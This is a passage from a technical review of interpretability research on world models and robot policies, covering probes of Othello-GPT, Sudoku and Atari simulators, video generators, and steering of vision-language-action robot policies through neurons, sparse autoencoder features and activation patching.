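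For harder videos, a linear probe can recover only a little information about physical plausibility from V-JEPA 2. On IntPhys2, a newer and more varied successor to IntPhys, Hristov and colleagues' probe reached 57.9 per cent accuracy on scenes it had not been trained on, compared with 85 to 95 per cent on IntPhys. A similar probe identified which of four colour and brightness versions of a video it was given with 97.7 per cent accuracy.

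Models that predict the results of actions had a similar problem. Hristov and colleagues tested three of them on a simulated block-pushing task. Prediction error rose when the models were given the reverse of the action taken, so they do use the action. But in one of them, DINO-WM, a colour change that altered the pixels by a similar amount raised the error about sixteen times as much, even though it didn't change how anything in the scene moved.

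## Do learned simulators hold a readable state of the world?

A model that predicts the next frame of a game needs some record of where the ball is, even if researchers cannot find that record. Simulators also allow a stricter test than video encoders do, because they predict moves or pictures. Researchers can edit a simulator's activations and compare its new prediction with what the rules of the game require. V-JEPA 2, a video encoder, predicts vectors that have no labelled meaning, so it is hard to say what a correct edit should produce.

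### A board learned from moves alone

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for later work with *Emergent World Representations*, in which they trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue records of Othello games. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Each token in the records was the name of a square, such as A4, and the model never received the board, the colours or the rules.

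After training on 20 million random games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when Li and colleagues trained the model on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves.

A nonlinear probe classified each square as black, white or empty with an error of 1.7 per cent. Linear probes had errors of at least 20 per cent, not much better than their 27 to 29 per cent on an untrained network. To test whether the model used this board information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe classified one square as a different colour. They then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. It did just as well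 on boards that no legal game could reach.

Othello-GPT therefore relied on a representation of the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that this representation, which had appeared nonlinear, was linear. Linear probes were almost perfectly accurate with the relabelling mentioned earlier, in which each disc is "mine" or "yours" for the player about to move. Editing also became simpler. Adding one vector at each layer to turn "yours" into "mine" left 0.10 errors per position, and adding the vector for "empty" to erase a disc left 0.02.

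### Why the coding mattered

Suppose the model stores two numbers for an occupied square. The number m is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The number p is 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is.

| About to move | Owner of the disc | (m, p) | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player about to move | (1, 1) | Black |
| Black | Opponent | (−1, 1) | White |
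| White | Player about to move | (1, −1) | White |
| White | Opponent | (−1, −1) | Black |

A linear probe can read the owner from m. The colour is the product m × p, which no weighted sum of m and p can give. When m is plotted against p, the two black cases are at opposite corners of a square and the two white cases are at the other corners, so no straight line separates black from white. A nonlinear probe can learn the product, which is why it succeeded with either set of labels.

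This probably also explains the 75 per cent accuracy of the linear probes for colour. On average over a game, about half of the squares are empty, so a probe that distinguishes occupied squares from empty ones but is at chance on colour would score about 75 per cent.

Coding each disc as "mine" or "yours" suits the task because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to every other move, and so collect the moves of one player. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the linear representation in an Othello-GPT with a single layer, so it doesn't require a deep network.

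However, Othello-GPT uses more than its internal board to predict moves. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the correct moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses simpler rules late in the game, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. Editing the internal board still changed its late moves correctly, with 0.11 errors per position, so the model seems to combine the board with these rules.

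### Rows, columns and boxes in Sudoku

Othello-GPT's variables correspond to squares, but *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) reports a model whose variables don't. The model is an eight-layer transformer trained on step-by-step solutions of Sudoku puzzles, in which every row, column and three-by-three box must contain each of the nine digits once. It solved 97.5 per cent of new puzzles.

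Linear probes for the digit in each cell peaked at 80 per cent accuracy. Probes for whether a digit was present in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers for all 243 combinations. Probes for which digits could still go into a cell were also perfect there, but their directions were not independent. For the same digit, the directions for two cells had a cosine similarity of about 0.33 if the cells shared a row, and about 0.65 if they shared both a row and a box. Directions for unrelated cells were close to perpendicular. One would expect these similarities if the model builds each direction from shared directions for rows, columns and boxes.

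The rules of Sudoku explain why cell contents are harder to read. A 5 can go into an empty cell only if its row, column and box contain no 5, and a linear probe can check this by adding up three present-or-absent values. Those values don't show where the 5s are, because a cell can be empty even when its row, column and box each contain a 5 elsewhere. The probes also read only the token at the end of the list of clues, so the model may still look up a particular cell's digit through attention.

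To test whether the model uses this representation, Kniazev and Fijalkow ran it on a board and on the same board one move later. They copied only the components for the new digit's row, column and box from the later run into the earlier one, as if the digit were already there. At the most sensitive layer, the score for that move fell by about 25 points from an average of 16.8, and the model's top choice changed in more than 99 per cent of cases. But the representation appears only around layer 4, and the same edit in the first three layers also lowered the score by 9 to 15 points and nearly always changed the top choice. Some of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the activations in general.

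In the traced circuit, some middle-layer heads attend to particular rows, columns or boxes, lower the scores of digits already there and raise those of missing digits. Disabling a head responsible for columns 4 to 6 raised the scores of illegal moves in those columns by 1.43 and slightly lowered them in other columns.

In the last layer, Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons that each respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. Each neuron raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell about equally. This is enough to select the right move because the earlier layers have already ranked the correct digit first in 98.8 per cent of these cases. On boards with two such cells, disabling the neurons for one cell lowered the score of its correct move by 11.4 points and raised the score of the other cell's correct move by 0.7.

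In both games, the readable variables are those the rules for the next move depend on, not necessarily those a person would write down first. But both models receive exact symbols and have to track a small, fully determined board, while a simulator that works from pixels must also find the objects.

### Two simulators of Breakout and Pong

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, looked for a game state in IRIS and DIAMOND. IRIS represents each frame as 16 tokens in a four-by-four grid, and its transformer has ten layers. DIAMOND's convolutional network narrows to a bottleneck and then widens again. Zhang took 10,000 frames from each of two Atari games, Breakout and Pong, and read the true positions from the console's memory. Zhang then trained linear and nonlinear probes on each layer to predict these positions. The table gives the best R² for Breakout.

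| Source of the activations | Probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | Linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | above 0.99 |
| IRIS | Nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | above 0.99 |
| DIAMOND | Linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | above 0.99 |
| DIAMOND | Nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | above 0.99 |
| Raw pixels | – | −1.31 | −0.48 | above 0.99 |

Zhang concludes that both simulators represent the game state approximately linearly, because the nonlinear probes did only slightly better than the linear ones. This is reasonable for the ball's horizontal position, but both kinds of probe missed about 40 per cent of the variation in its vertical position, so the small gap between them there is weak evidence of linearity. The results for the paddle and the score are not evidence of learning, since a probe can read both from the pixels. In Pong, which has no bricks, linear probes read the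 ball's position with scores of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

The raw-pixel score of −1.31 for the ball is weaker evidence than it looks. It is worse than a constant guess, which suggests that the probe overfitted thousands of pixel values to a limited number of frames. In IRIS, the network that turns frames into tokens already gives a score of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer adds only 0.02.

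DIAMOND shows a clearer change with depth. In Breakout, linear probes for the ball's position failed in the early layers, did best at the bottleneck and then got worse. At one late stage, a linear probe scored −0.27 and a nonlinear one scored 0.91. Zhang suggests that DIAMOND's connections from early to late layers, which bypass the bottleneck, mix in detail that makes the position harder to read linearly.

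### Does shifting the activations move the ball?

In the main causal test, Zhang adds a multiple of a probe's direction to the activations in a middle layer of IRIS and measures how much the predicted tokens change. Larger shifts produce larger changes, with correlations of about 0.97 for the ball and the paddle. Zhang takes this as confirmation that IRIS uses these directions.

It is weak confirmation because the study does not report a comparison with random directions or whether the ball moved to the intended place in the predicted frame. At the largest reported shift, the prediction changed by about 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle (measured as KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical), so the ball's direction had very little effect. In the Othello studies, by contrast, the researchers knew which moves should become legal after an edit and counted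 the errors.

Attention patterns give some further clues. Each of IRIS's 40 heads attends more to some of the 16 grid positions than to others, and the four most selective heads focus on different regions. Zhang describes heads that attend to game objects, but the maps average each head's attention over many frames. They can therefore show that a head attends more to the area with the bricks, but not that it follows a moving ball.

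Zhang also replaced one token at a time with zeros, an average token or a random entry from IRIS's vocabulary. The tokens' order of importance was nearly the same with all three replacements. In Breakout, the token for the corner with the score and some bricks mattered most, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens. It is also the first token of the frame, and first tokens often act as attention sinks in language models, so its importance may have little to do with the score. The correlation between a token's effect and its distance from the ball was 0.56 in Breakout and 0.13 in Pong. Taken literally, tokens farther from the ball mattered more.

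There is good evidence that linear probes can read much of the game state from IRIS and DIAMOND, but little evidence that the simulators use the directions those probes found to make predictions. Breakout and Pong are also two-dimensional games with few objects, and the probes used single frames, so they didn't test for the ball's velocity. A better test would shift IRIS's activations along the probe's direction for the ball, decode the predicted tokens into an image and measure where the ball appears. Shifting the activations by random vectors of the same length would serve as a control.

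### An edit that lasts for twelve steps

In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) ran this stricter kind of test on a much simpler simulator, a recurrent network that has a state of 192 numbers and predicts how two discs move and collide. The network receives noisy positions and velocities instead of pictures, and its training included examples in which a disc's velocity suddenly changed.

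Liu and Chen first recorded how the network's state differed between the two runs in each of 1,024 pairs, where the runs differed only in one component of one disc's velocity. They then found the few directions that accounted for most of these differences. They used a linear formula to calculate how far to move the state along each direction, given the current positions and velocities and the desired change. They applied the edit once, let the network run for 12 steps without new input, and compared the result with the discs' true course after such a change.

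Four directions were enough for the edits to work, but one or two were not. Liu and Chen then repeated the same procedure, unchanged, on three newly trained networks. Two passed, with 87 to 100 per cent of the edits succeeding. The third failed because only 71 per cent of its edits succeeded in runs without a collision. Random edits of the same size did not produce the intended course in any network, and edits meant for the other disc also failed.

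This is strong evidence that the network uses the edited information, because its later predictions carry the change forward. The effect spreads to the rest of the state almost immediately, so the result doesn't mean that the network stores the world in four numbers. The method failed for positions, where edits to the right disc did not stand out clearly enough from the controls. Liu and Chen point out that earlier work, including Zhang's, had shown that shifts can alter predictions, but not that an edited state leads to the intended future.

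### A readable state does not guarantee a correct forecast

A simulator can represent the present accurately and still predict the future badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a world model faithful if two routes lead to the same vector:

predict(encode(s), a) = encode(next(s, a))

In the equation, s is the true state of the world and a is an action. On the left side, the model encodes the current state and predicts the effect of the action. On the right side, the action takes place and the model encodes the resulting state. Different states must also have different encodings. Probes test only the encoding. Violations of the equation were measured by letting a model predict many steps ahead from its own predictions, then calculating R² between the predicted vectors and the encodings of the states that actually occurred.

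They studied three systems that learn to predict in their own vector space. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 use task rewards to learn, while LeWM learns without rewards and plans afterwards. The tasks were simple simulations, such as swinging up a pole attached to a cart. Nonlinear probes read positions with errors mostly 0 to 7 per cent as large as those on shuffled data, and velocities with errors 3 to 22 per cent as large.

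A single frame doesn't show velocity, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also trained versions that received one frame at a time along with the true velocities. In the test, these versions received the velocities only at the start and had to predict the rest. The table shows the results for the cart and pole.

| | Error in reading velocity | Agreement after 10 steps | Agreement after 30 steps | Reward |
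|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 1.8% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | 1.3% | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 performed the task almost as well as a version trained on the exact state, which scored 878. Yet TD-MPC2's predictions 30 steps ahead bore almost no relation to what actually happened. A probe would have recovered velocity from its representation almost perfectly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the parts of the system trained on rewards can compensate for a poor simulator. LeWM predicted much better, but its planning horizon was too short for swinging up the pole.

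These three systems, all in very simple environments, can't show how common the problem is, but they do show that neither a successful probe nor a successful agent is evidence of a good simulator.

Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, found subnetworks that kept the agent's full performance on memory tasks with as little as 0.16 per cent of the parameters, and used them to edit its behaviour with a 90 per cent success rate. The subnetworks also improved undertrained copies of the model. This suggests that the search for a subnetwork can itself add ability, so 0.16 per cent may understate how much of the network DreamerV3 normally uses. The results concern the agent's memory and behaviour rather than the accuracy of its predictions.

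### Video generators and their many steps

A language model produces each token in one pass through its layers, so "the activation after layer 10" identifies a single vector for each token. A diffusion model runs the same network dozens of times, removing a little noise each time. The layer-10 activation at an early step, when the picture is mostly noise, may represent something different from the layer-10 activation at a late step. With 30 layers and 100 steps, there are 3,000 activations to probe for each part of a video. An edit made at one step may also disappear in later steps.

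Real videos pose another problem because the generator didn't make them and so has no activations for them. A simple solution is to add random noise to a real video and run the network on the result. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) probed the generators CogVideoX and Wan, and could partly separate plausible from implausible videos using the middle layers, even at high noise levels. They also used this signal to drop unpromising videos before the generator had finished them. On the smaller CogVideoX, this matched the quality of finishing four videos and picking the best, and took 37 per cent less time.

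Esmati and colleagues object that random noise takes the model away from the path it would have followed to produce that video. They run the generator backwards instead, from the finished video towards noise:

earlier state = later state − (step size) × v(later state)

where v is the rate of change that the network predicts. This is approximate, since an exact reversal would need v at the earlier state, which is still unknown.

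Linear probes distinguished possible from impossible events with 81.3 per cent accuracy on the smallest version of the video generator Wan and 71.4 per cent on V-JEPA 2, averaged over all layers. This averaging favours Wan, because roughly the first third of V-JEPA 2's layers are near chance on such tests. V-JEPA 2's best layers do about as well as Wan's best, which reached 88.9 per cent. A more secure finding is that probes on the compressed video that the generators receive as input were at chance, so the generators' own layers must make plausibility readable. Linear probes also recovered a thrown ball's starting position almost perfectly, and its starting velocity with an R² of 0.88 in Wan and at least 0.99 in two other generators.

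A probe on Wan was 82 per cent accurate with 100 backward steps but only 57 per cent accurate with 20, even though the generator could still reconstruct the video from 20 steps with only mild loss of quality. Someone who used too few steps would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent plausibility.

These results show what probes can decode. In CogVideoX and LTX, as in Wan, the layers that were easiest to read were not the ones where corruption did the most damage. CogVideoX was most sensitive to corruption in its early layers, and LTX in both its early and late layers. The best sign that generators use such information is still the experiment by Kneifl and colleagues, who made a ball roll the other way in some of the finished videos.

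### Genie, Sora and Cosmos

No published study appears to examine the internal activations of Genie (Google DeepMind's generator of playable environments), Sora (OpenAI's video generator) or Cosmos (NVIDIA's video models for robotics). Google DeepMind and OpenAI have not released the weights of Genie and Sora, so outside researchers can't probe them. Cosmos is open, and the backward method should in principle work on its diffusion models.

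*StatePlay* (2026) compared several smaller game generators and found that they produced convincing pictures but had trouble following the game's rules. The team knew of no open game generator that explicitly predicts the game's state, so they built one that predicts it together with each frame. The predicted states scored 0.947 on the paper's measure of agreement with the true states. A built-in state is easier to inspect than one that researchers must find with probes, but it could be accurate without controlling the picture. Researchers could test this by changing the predicted state and checking whether the next frame changes to match.

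## Can a robot be steered through concepts inherited from language?

Researchers can edit a robot policy's activations and see how the robot's movement changes. Most current policies contain a language model, which gives researchers many concepts to try. For example, an activation direction that once helped the model write the word "slow" might now slow down a robot arm. Several such edits have worked at least partly, though the policies may simply have inherited the concepts with the language model's weights.

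### Where the movements come out

Researchers turn a vision-language model into a vision-language-action model (VLA) by training it on recordings that contain camera images, an instruction and the movements that followed. OpenVLA, which is built on the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, outputs movements as tokens. So does pi-0-FAST, a version of pi-0, the predecessor of pi-0.5. Researchers can therefore use either model's output head to translate activations from its earlier layers into tokens.

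In pi-0.5, a vision-language model called PaliGemma processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller action expert produces the movements. Both have 18 layers. The action expert receives information from PaliGemma only by attending to the keys and values that PaliGemma's layers compute. Researchers can still read PaliGemma's vectors as words, but not the action expert's. Because the action expert uses only PaliGemma's keys and values, editing PaliGemma's vectors after a given layer can affect the movements only through the keys and values of later layers, and editing them after the last layer has no effect on the movements.

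### Switching on the word "slow"

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used the feed-forward layers, whose output is a weighted sum:

FeedForward(x) = f₁(x) w₁ + f₂(x) w₂ + … + f_m(x) w_m

Here f_i(x) is the activation of neuron i on input x, and w_i is the neuron's value vector, which stays fixed after training. Applying the output head to w_i shows which tokens the neuron promotes.

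Researchers sampled ten value vectors per layer from PaliGemma and from a pi-0 policy built on it. They counted a vector as meaningful if at least four of its top 30 tokens followed a common pattern. Meaningful patterns were about as common after robot training as before. One vector in the robot policy promoted "tough", "strength" and "strong", and another promoted Spanish first names. Four out of 30 is a low threshold, though, and some patterns, such as the first names, are of little use for moving objects and may remain only because nothing in robot training removed them.

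Action tokens made up at least a few per cent of the top tokens at every layer of both pi-0 and OpenVLA, and were most common in the last layer. Häon and colleagues conclude that the policies work on their movements from the earliest layers. This conclusion is subject to the usual problem with the logit lens, which is that early layers may not share the output head's coordinates.

To steer a policy, they chose a cluster S of neurons with related words, such as "fast" or "up", and fixed their activations at a number α. This changes the layer's output by

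Σ (α − f_i(x)) w_i, summed over the neurons in S

If α is 10, a neuron with an activation of 0.5 contributes an extra 9.5 times its value vector.

The first test used OpenVLA in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Across ten tasks with ten rollouts each, steering with "fast" clusters moved the gripper 27.73 per cent farther on average than steering with "slow" clusters. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the effect sizes ranged from almost nothing (−0.09 standard deviations) to large (1.42). The average compares the two clusters with each other, so it doesn't show whether "fast" sped the robot up or "slow" held it back. The test measured displacement rather than task success, so a robot that swung wide of its target would also score highly.

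The tests on a real UR5 arm had better controls. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned pi-0-FAST on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, without mentioning either in the instructions. They fixed the activations of six neurons at 10 and compared the result with making no intervention, using six random neurons, and adding words to the prompt, with ten rollouts per condition. The "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the smallest movements, while random neurons changed little. The "high" and "fast" neurons also made little difference, perhaps because the policy already moved high and fast.

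Adding words to the prompt had a weaker effect than steering the neurons, but the prompts were odd. One, "low place penguin in basket", was unlike any instruction in the fine-tuning data. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered movements, and the researchers compared these with what the steered policy would have done. The result therefore doesn't show whether the robot could finish the task while steered.

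The words among a vector's top tokens may also matter less than they seem to. One of the six "slow" vectors had four action tokens in its top ten, so activating that neuron could directly raise the scores of those movements without the policy using any concept of slowness.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tried the method on a real robot running pi-0.5. They told the robot to "Approach the chips" and switched on six neurons for "red" or "yellow", with ten rollouts per condition. This did not consistently draw the arm towards the matching colour, and the results overlapped with those for random neurons. Naming the colour in the prompt worked better. The experiment is not a strict replication, because choosing a target differs from changing speed and pi-0.5 has a separate action expert, but it shows that the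 method can't be relied on for every concept or policy.

### A robot that hovers over the bowl

Value vectors limit researchers to single neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) instead trained SAEs on pi-0.5 and OpenVLA. The researchers first averaged each moment's tokens into a single vector. They judged 95 of 120 sampled features interpretable, meaning that each was active during a recognisable event or scene.

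Most features seemed to be memories of particular demonstrations. Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features by hand for each dataset and trained a classifier to separate general features, which switch on briefly in many episodes, from memorised ones, which stay active through a few similar episodes. In PaliGemma, the classifier labelled 97.4 per cent of features as memorised when the policy was fine-tuned on LIBERO, and 89.2 per cent when it was fine-tuned on DROID, a more varied collection of real-world demonstrations. In OpenVLA the figure was 99.6 per cent. These shares depend on the classifier and the episodes used, and the classifier probably mislabelled some general features for rare events as memorised. The difference between LIBERO and DROID is more informative, and suggests that varied training data leads to more general features.

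Swann and colleagues steered pi-0.5 with two general features from PaliGemma's layer 5 by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to every token. The first feature is active when the gripper is above an object and about to grasp it. When it was turned up, the robot approached the object and hovered above it without picking it up. The second is active while the robot carries something. Turning it up made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way.

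Each edit was tested on three simulated tasks and compared with unsteered rollouts, not with random directions. The edits made the robot fail its task, but in the way the feature's description would suggest, so they are a small step towards the grade of prediction. They were also favourable examples, since many features with equally clear meanings had weak or unpredictable effects when Swann and colleagues steered with them.

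Neither of these features corresponds to an obvious word. The policy probably learned them from robot demonstrations, which makes them less likely than "slow" to have been inherited from the language model.

### Features tied to events

Jin and colleagues identified important moments by finding where the gripper's path changes, and grouped similar moments within each task. They then ranked SAE features by how sharply their activation rose, fell or spiked at those moments. The method therefore doesn't require anyone to recognise a pattern in the features first.

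To test a feature, they multiplied its strength z by a factor α:

h′ = h + (α − 1) z d

Here d is the feature's direction, and α = 0 removes the feature. The edit doesn't change whatever the SAE failed to capture. This matters because OpenVLA performs much worse when SAE reconstructions replace its activations. At the last layer, the SAE explained 99.5 per cent of the variance, yet using its reconstruction cut task success from 68.0 to 34.8 per cent. At three earlier layers, success fell almost to zero. Pi-0.5 kept a success rate of at least 95 per cent with its SAEs.

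The table shows average success on the LIBERO tasks after removing one feature at a time. Ranges cover the four layers tested.

| Part of the policy | No edit | Event features | Features most active overall | Random active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| Pi-0.5, PaliGemma | about 97% | 94–96% | 94–97% | about 96% |
| Pi-0.5, action expert | 96.4% | 0–15% | 0–0.2% | 73–96% |

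In OpenVLA, timing clearly helped identify features that matter. In PaliGemma, no single feature mattered much. In the action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature made the policy fail, so ranking features by events worked no better than ranking them by average activation.

Removing a strong feature also changes the activations more than removing a weak one, which makes random features a weak baseline. Jin and colleagues therefore also tested edits of equal size. Weakening the selected feature in the action expert reduced success from 99 to 77 per cent, only slightly lower than the 79.5 per cent that resulted from the same change along a high-variance direction found without an SAE. Along a random direction, the change reduced success to 89 per cent. In OpenVLA, none of these milder edits had a measurable effect.

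The features weren't specific to a task either. Suppressing a feature chosen for one task reduced success on a different task by about as much. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 percentage points on the task the feature was chosen for and by 17.3 on a different one. The features may represent parts of a movement that many tasks share, such as reaching or grasping.

A more useful kind of steering would change how a robot does a task without making it fail. In simulation, amplifying one action-expert feature by half made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher, and all 20 attempts still succeeded. Another feature, picked at random, added 6.1 cm, and all 30 attempts succeeded. In a follow-up with new starting positions, a feature chosen for its timing raised a bowl 0.9 cm higher than no edit and 2.2 cm higher than an equally amplified random feature. A feature for lifting milk did no better than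 a random one. So some features change how high the robot lifts, but there is still no dependable way to choose them in advance.

### Correcting a reading

Linear probes offer another way to steer. Swann and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues used them to read object positions and actions from OpenVLA, with over 90 per cent accuracy at most layers. Molinari and colleagues tested whether OpenVLA's activations also encode how the world changes from one state to the next, and found signs that they do. Both results are about decoding this information, not using it to steer the robot.

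Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, combined such readings with interventions, borrowing ideas from control theory. An observer is a linear probe that reads a property while the robot runs, and a controller changes the activations to bring the reading to a desired value. If the reading is w · h + b and the target is c, the smallest change that achieves this is

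h′ = h + (c − w · h − b) w / ‖w‖²

Unlike in ordinary steering, the push shrinks as the probe's reading nears the target and stops once it gets there, so it should disturb the policy less. The formula guarantees only that the reading changes, so we can only tell from the robot's movements whether the policy uses what the probe reads. Swann and colleagues, who share an author with Buurmeijer and colleagues' study, summarise its result as reliable steering with minimal interventions while the robot keeps responding to new images. Buurmeijer and colleagues warn that insights from language models don't transfer trivially to VLAs, partly because many VLAs combine a transformer with a different kind of network that generates movements.

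### Swapping the noun

The most successful steering so far replaces one object with another inside the policy. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) studies MolmoAct2, an open VLA, using an SAE variant whose features are each a block of three directions instead of one. A block can represent a curve or surface that an ordinary SAE would have to split across several features.

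In the first test, two objects stood at opposite ends of a table, and the instruction named one of them. The researchers copied activations at three places in the network from a run aimed at the other object. They then searched for the few features that reproduced most of the effect and tested them in arrangements not used for the search. In the results table, recovery is the share of the full copy's effect on the planned movement that these features reproduced.

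| Tokens edited | What the edit changes | Three-direction features | Ordinary SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The noun, layer 3 | Which object to look for | 2.2 features, 83.8% recovery | 3.5 features, 81.9% recovery |
| 63 image patches, layer 7 | Where the objects appear to be | 20.4 features, 84.6% recovery | 36.3 features, 97.3% recovery |
| The token that movements are read from, layer 23 | Where the arm should go | 1 feature, 99.7% recovery | 1 feature, 98.2% recovery |

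The two kinds of feature did about equally well overall, but ordinary SAE features were clearly better on image patches. At layer 23, adding one fixed vector redirected the arm, even for pairs of objects not used in the search. A single direction may be enough there because the target was always at one of two ends of the table. Similarly, Kneifl and colleagues needed only left and right to steer a rolling ball.

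The researchers then let the policy complete whole tasks while they edited only the noun. The robot was told to put one object in a basket. With the three-direction features, it went for the other object in all 60 trials and put it in the basket in 93.3 per cent of them. With ordinary SAE features, the rates were 88.3 and 75 per cent. The positions of the objects and the basket varied, so the robot wasn't replaying a fixed path.

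This is strong evidence that the policy uses its representation of the noun. But the edit replaces features of "banana" with features of "apple" at the instruction's "banana" token, so it has nearly the same effect as changing the instruction. A language model would probably respond similarly.

### Using the inside of a policy to decide what to train

Interpretability can also guide fine-tuning. In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) used 20 demonstrations of a task to choose which attention heads in PaliGemma to fine-tune. For each moment in a demonstration, they found the moments in other demonstrations where a head's output was most similar, and averaged the robot's actions at those moments. A head scored well if this average was close to the true action. They fine-tuned the query weights of the best 20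 of 144 heads, along with feed-forward layers and a few smaller parts.

On a real Franka arm, pi-0's average success rate over five tasks, with 40 trials per task, rose from 53 per cent with standard fine-tuning to 69.5 per cent with Mitra and colleagues' method. For pi-0.5, it rose from 61.5 to 68.5 per cent, although standard fine-tuning was still better at pressing a button. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attention heads, because standard fine-tuning also trained the image encoder and the action expert, which Mitra and colleagues froze.

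In a fairer comparison, with those parts frozen, training all 144 heads gave 45 per cent success at placing a marker in a mug, compared with 72.5 per cent for the selected 20. Training 20 random heads would be an even better control, because it would separate the benefit of choosing the right heads from the benefit of training fewer. In another test, training the selected queries without the feed-forward layers gave 10 per cent success, compared with 80 per cent for training both. The heads may therefore be useful for choosing where to train, while most of the learning happens outside them.

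*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* uses a feature to choose training data instead. One feature in pi-0.5 is active when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. The researchers used it to find similar moments in DROID, then trained a new policy that ignored the movements at those moments, about 1.4 per cent of the total. When someone closed the gripper too early, the new policy took 12.9 seconds on average to reopen it, compared with 3.1 seconds for a policy trained on everything and 4.3 seconds for one that ignored randomly chosen moments. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives a somewhat larger change, from 1.9 to 14.3 seconds.) Without such disturbances, the new policy completed all 20 trials. The feature therefore predicted which data would teach a newly trained policy to recover.

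### What a policy without language could show

Steering with "slow" or "apple" tests whether a language model's concepts are connected to movement after robot training. Evidently at least some are, in some policies. The UR5 result is more surprising because no movement in the fine-tuning data was labelled as slow. But the policy had already trained on many other robot demonstrations with written instructions, and could have learned the link there. These results don't show whether a network that never processed text would represent speed or objects along steerable directions.

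Features for hovering, lifting and recovering from a failed grasp are better evidence that the methods work beyond language, because they concern movement and have no obvious source in text. The action expert is a particularly useful case because it outputs only movements. But it uses PaliGemma's keys and values throughout, so its features could depend on concepts from language.

ACT, a policy with 80 million parameters, is a much cleaner comparison because it has no language model. *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, by Grant, Zhao and Wang, applied SAEs, linear probes and the copying of activations between runs to ACT, pi-0.5 and a version of OpenVLA, in a study with more than 25,000 rollouts. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) extends SAEs to world-action models, which predict future images as well as movements, and sorts their features by when they are active. *Detecting and Explaining Robot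 Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies SAEs to VLAs to detect failures, which is useful in practice but doesn't separate the two explanations.

Researchers could adapt Häon and colleagues' speed experiment to ACT, even though its neurons can't be read as words. They could train ACT on the same slow and fast demonstrations, subtract its average activations during fast movements from those during slow ones, and add the difference to its activations while it runs. If the robot slowed down and still finished its task, and random vectors of the same length had no such effect, then a steerable direction for speed would not require a language model.

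## Does a robot policy use the information found inside it?

Steering experiments show that some edits to a policy's activations change its movements, but they don't show what the policy relies on when nobody edits it. Grant and colleagues ran the largest study of that question. Its revised version, from November 2026, covers more than 420,000 rollouts, almost all in simulation, with five VLAs: pi-0.5, GR00T N1.5, SmolVLA, X-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements instead of tokens. It also includes ACT, the small policy without language.

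### Activations from another task

In the main experiment, the researchers recorded activations in pi-0.5's action expert while the policy did task A. They then gave the policy scene B and instruction B, and at every step t overwrote the output of the expert's last two layers with the recording:

h(t) in run B ← h(t) in run A

To decide which task the robot then carried out, they compared its movements with an ordinary run of each task:

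Δ = cos(movements, ordinary run of A) − cos(movements, ordinary run of B)

A rollout counts as task A if Δ is above 0.05, as task B if Δ is below −0.05, and as a tie otherwise. The override rate is the share of non-tied rollouts that count as task A. A stricter version is the share of all rollouts, ties included, with Δ above zero.

| Policy | Rollouts | Ties | Override rate with ties included | Measured from |
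|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi-0.5 | 1,968 | 0.3% | 99.6% | Action vectors |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 20.9% | 77.9% | Action vectors |
| X-VLA | 2,907 | 32.7% | 52.8% | Gripper velocity |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0% | 52.1% | A separate classifier without ties |
| GR00T N1.5 | 180 | 5.6% | 6.7% | Gripper velocity |

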